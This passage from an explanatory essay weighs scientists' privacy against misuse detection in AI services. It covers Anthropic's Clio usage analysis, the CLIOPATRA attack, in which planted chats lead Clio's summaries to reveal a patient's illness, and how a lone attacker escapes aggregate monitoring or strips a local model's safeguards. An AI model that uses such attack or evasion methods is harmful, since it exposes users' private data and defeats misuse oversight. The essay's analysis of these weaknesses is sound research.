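A provider doesn't need to show anyone individual conversations to learn what people generally use its model for. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its main steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
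2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that reveals private information.

Clio might put the virologist's chats in a group called "explain vaccine development", with no mention of her method. In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats, it assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

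This kind of analysis could help measure the burden on scientists. Tamkin and colleagues used it to find harmless subjects that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged, including advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A provider could use the same method to estimate and publish the share of virology conversations that its software wrongly flags.

Outsiders could do such a study too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own questions but saw only categories and percentages. However, a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to catch the mistake.

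#### Why summaries don't identify a misuser

Discarding small groups protects the virologist but also hides a lone attacker. In the earlier example, 10 of a million users were planning serious misuse. If Clio discarded groups with fewer than 50 accounts, those 10 could never form a visible group of their own. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot determine what a user intends.

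For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and it can link the results to accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic used this version to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Because this version combines cross-session detection with human review, it gives the virologist much less privacy than the research version. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees have no access to raw conversations, but this seems to apply only to the research version.

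Even the research version might leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and planted chats designed to be grouped with the patient's chat and make the model reveal the patient's illness in its summary. The attack worked on up to 65% of the target chats, but on fewer when Clio analysed more conversations.

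Anthropic reported that outside auditors could not identify any users from its pilot data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider outsiders who plant conversations. A competitor who knew roughly what the virologist was working on might try something similar, but her chat would have to be in the sample, and the original Clio study excluded business accounts.

### Running the model locally

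The virologist can avoid the provider by downloading a model and running it on her own computer or her company's servers. No AI company can then log her questions, hand them to a court or suspend her account. Her employer could still keep a log, and a hacker could break into its network.

A public website will compare a new gene with millions of published ones, but the search sends the gene to whoever runs the site. Drug companies have long avoided this by keeping private copies of sequence databases and searching them on their own networks. A recent copy gives nearly the same results as the website.

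A scientist who runs an AI model privately usually has to accept a different model. Developers don't release the weights of the leading commercial models, and the best downloadable ones are some months behind. The gap is wider for a laboratory without powerful computers. The memory that a model's weights need is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

If each weight is stored in 4 bits, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and fits on a laptop. A model with 229 billion weights needs about 115 gigabytes, and Asad and Grunseid ran one of that size on four data-centre chips.

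The decision rule for a single question shows when a weaker model is good enough. In the original example, the expected costs of a flag and a leak came to $300. A local model removes nearly all of that, so the commercial model is the better choice only if its answer is worth at least $300 more, ignoring the cost of hardware. The answer to a hard question about her measurements might be worth that much. General questions about published vaccines reveal little, so she can ask a commercial model those anyway. In virology, the commercial model's advantage may also be smaller than usual, because the provider's safeguards may block her question or send it to a weaker model.

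An attacker who runs a local model gets the same secrecy. He can remove the model's safeguards, and no provider will notice if he asks worrying questions for a month. Local models are some months behind the best hosted ones, but that may not hinder him for long. He still needs to obtain biological material, though, and a synthesis company can screen his order no matter which model he used.

### The methods compared

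The table includes customer-held logs for comparison.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Misuse still detectable | Cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNA screening | The ordered sequence | The screening service, but not the company making the DNA | Orders that match listed hazards or their predicted variants | Free; exemptions need a biosafety officer's approval | In operation, but voluntary |
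| Sealed synthesis records | Past orders | Everyone without the keys, until an emergency | The source of a threat, after it appears | Storage and trusted keyholders | Proposed |
| Homomorphic encryption | Question and answer | The provider | Almost nothing | Very slow answers from small models | Research preview |
| Protected hardware | Question and answer during processing | The provider's staff and many intruders | Whatever software in the sealed area can recognise | About 1–3% of speed if well configured; expert inspection | In use at some companies; OpenAI is testing it |
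| Customer-held log | Stored questions | The provider's staff | Patterns across many requests | Storage and staff to review flags | Early release to businesses |
| Aggregate analysis | Individual chats | Analysts and the public | Widespread misuse, but not a lone attacker | About $49 per 100,000 chats in 2024 | In use at Anthropic |
| Local model | Everything the user types | Everyone outside the laboratory | Nothing, until the user orders materials | Hardware and a model some months behind | Available now |

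Protected hardware and customer-held logs work best together, because the hardware can protect the virologist's question while the model is answering and the log can protect it afterwards. OpenAI's package is designed to combine the two, but for now the virologist's company can use it only if it has a place in the pilot. Until it gets one, the company can run a local model for questions about the unfiled invention.
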